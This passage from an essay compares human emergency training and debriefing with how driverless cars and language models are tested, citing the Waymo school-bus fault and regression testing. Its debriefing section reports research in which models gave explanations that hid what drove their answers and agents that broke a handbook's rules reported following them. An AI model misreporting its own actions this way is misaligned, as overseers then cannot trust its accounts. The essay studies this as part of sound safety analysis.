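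McCloskey and Cohen showed the effect in a real network in 1989. They trained it on sums that added one, then on sums that added two, and it quickly lost its ability to do the first set. The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, as *M4World* did with ordinary driving. Another is to penalise changes to the parameters that matter most for old skills. Both work best for skills the developer remembers to protect, and a rare emergency with a handful of examples is easy to overlook.

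Engineers look for such losses with regression tests. They keep a library of situations that earlier versions handled correctly, run each new version through all of them, and investigate anything it now gets wrong. One run per situation isn't enough, because a version whose success rate for some emergency has fallen from 99% to 90% will still pass a single run nine times in ten. It will pass all of 30 varied runs only about 4% of the time. But a version that still succeeds 99% of the time will fail at least one of the 30 about a quarter of the time, so engineers have to decide how many failures justify holding back a release.

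The school-bus fault was a regression, though not necessarily a case of forgetting. It came from an old feature that had been harmless until it began receiving the new predictions. The cars correctly slowed or stopped for the bus at first, so a test would have had to continue beyond that point to catch the fault, perhaps until the bus folded its stop arm.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's fix worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. A developer in this position can reinstall an earlier version of the software exactly as it was, which a flying school cannot do with a pilot. But this also brings back the earlier version's faults, so it is only a stopgap.

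Trainers have to decide how long people can go between refreshers. Elapsed time hardly matters for a machine, but its developer should repeat every emergency test whenever the software changes, even if the change seems unrelated to emergencies.

### Fear and responsibility

Pilots can die in a crash, lose their licence or spend years thinking about a mistake. Fear harms performance in the moment, but it also gives people a reason to prepare and to speak up when something looks wrong. A neural network that drives a car has no such stake. Training can penalise crashes heavily, but the penalty only adjusts the network's parameters and doesn't give it a reason to prepare.

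This does not obviously make machines less safe. The doctors who treated Elaine Bromiley cared about the result, but that didn't help them switch to another technique. When a machine drives, someone is still responsible, but it is harder to tell who. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus whose lights were flashing. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

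The worker gave a wrong answer, but Waymo had designed its system so that one wrong answer from someone in another state could override a correct decision to stop. Retraining or dismissing the worker would leave that design in place. For machines, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

With machines, the temptation to hide mistakes moves from the operator to the company. Pilots fear punishment for their errors, so aviation protects those who report them. A driverless car's recordings don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but the company that owns them has a reputation and a permit to lose. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian in a San Francisco crash. Regulators therefore need access to the recordings themselves.

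### Debriefing a machine

An instructor who debriefs a midwife asks what she was thinking. A developer can ask a language model the same question, but its fluent answer may have little to do with what produced the action. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and their explanations sounded sensible but almost never mentioned the pattern.

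Models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time. That model is old now, and newer ones may disclose more. But this year Panavas and colleagues found that agents that had broken a handbook's rules usually reported following them.

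People do this too. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Captain Haynes couldn't say how his crew had thought of steering with the engines, and Klein's fire officers were reconstructing decisions from memory. A crew's account is still worth more than a model's at present, mainly because instructors have long experience of how people misremember and can compare two pilots' versions of the same minute.

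Machines have a different advantage because engineers can replay the event. They can load the recorded data into the same version of the software, fold the bus's stop arm a second earlier, and see whether the car still pulls away. If a model generates its words partly at random, they can run the same moment a hundred times. A human crew can't relive the seconds before an emergency without knowing how it ended. Replays show which details changed the decision, and engineers can use them to check the model's own explanation. For example, if the explanation is that the model acted because of a warning light, removing the light should change what it does.

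A debriefing also teaches the people who take part, as it did Savoldelli's trainee anaesthetists, but a model learns nothing lasting from explaining its mistake unless someone adds the explanation to its notes or training. Someone should also test whether the addition helped.
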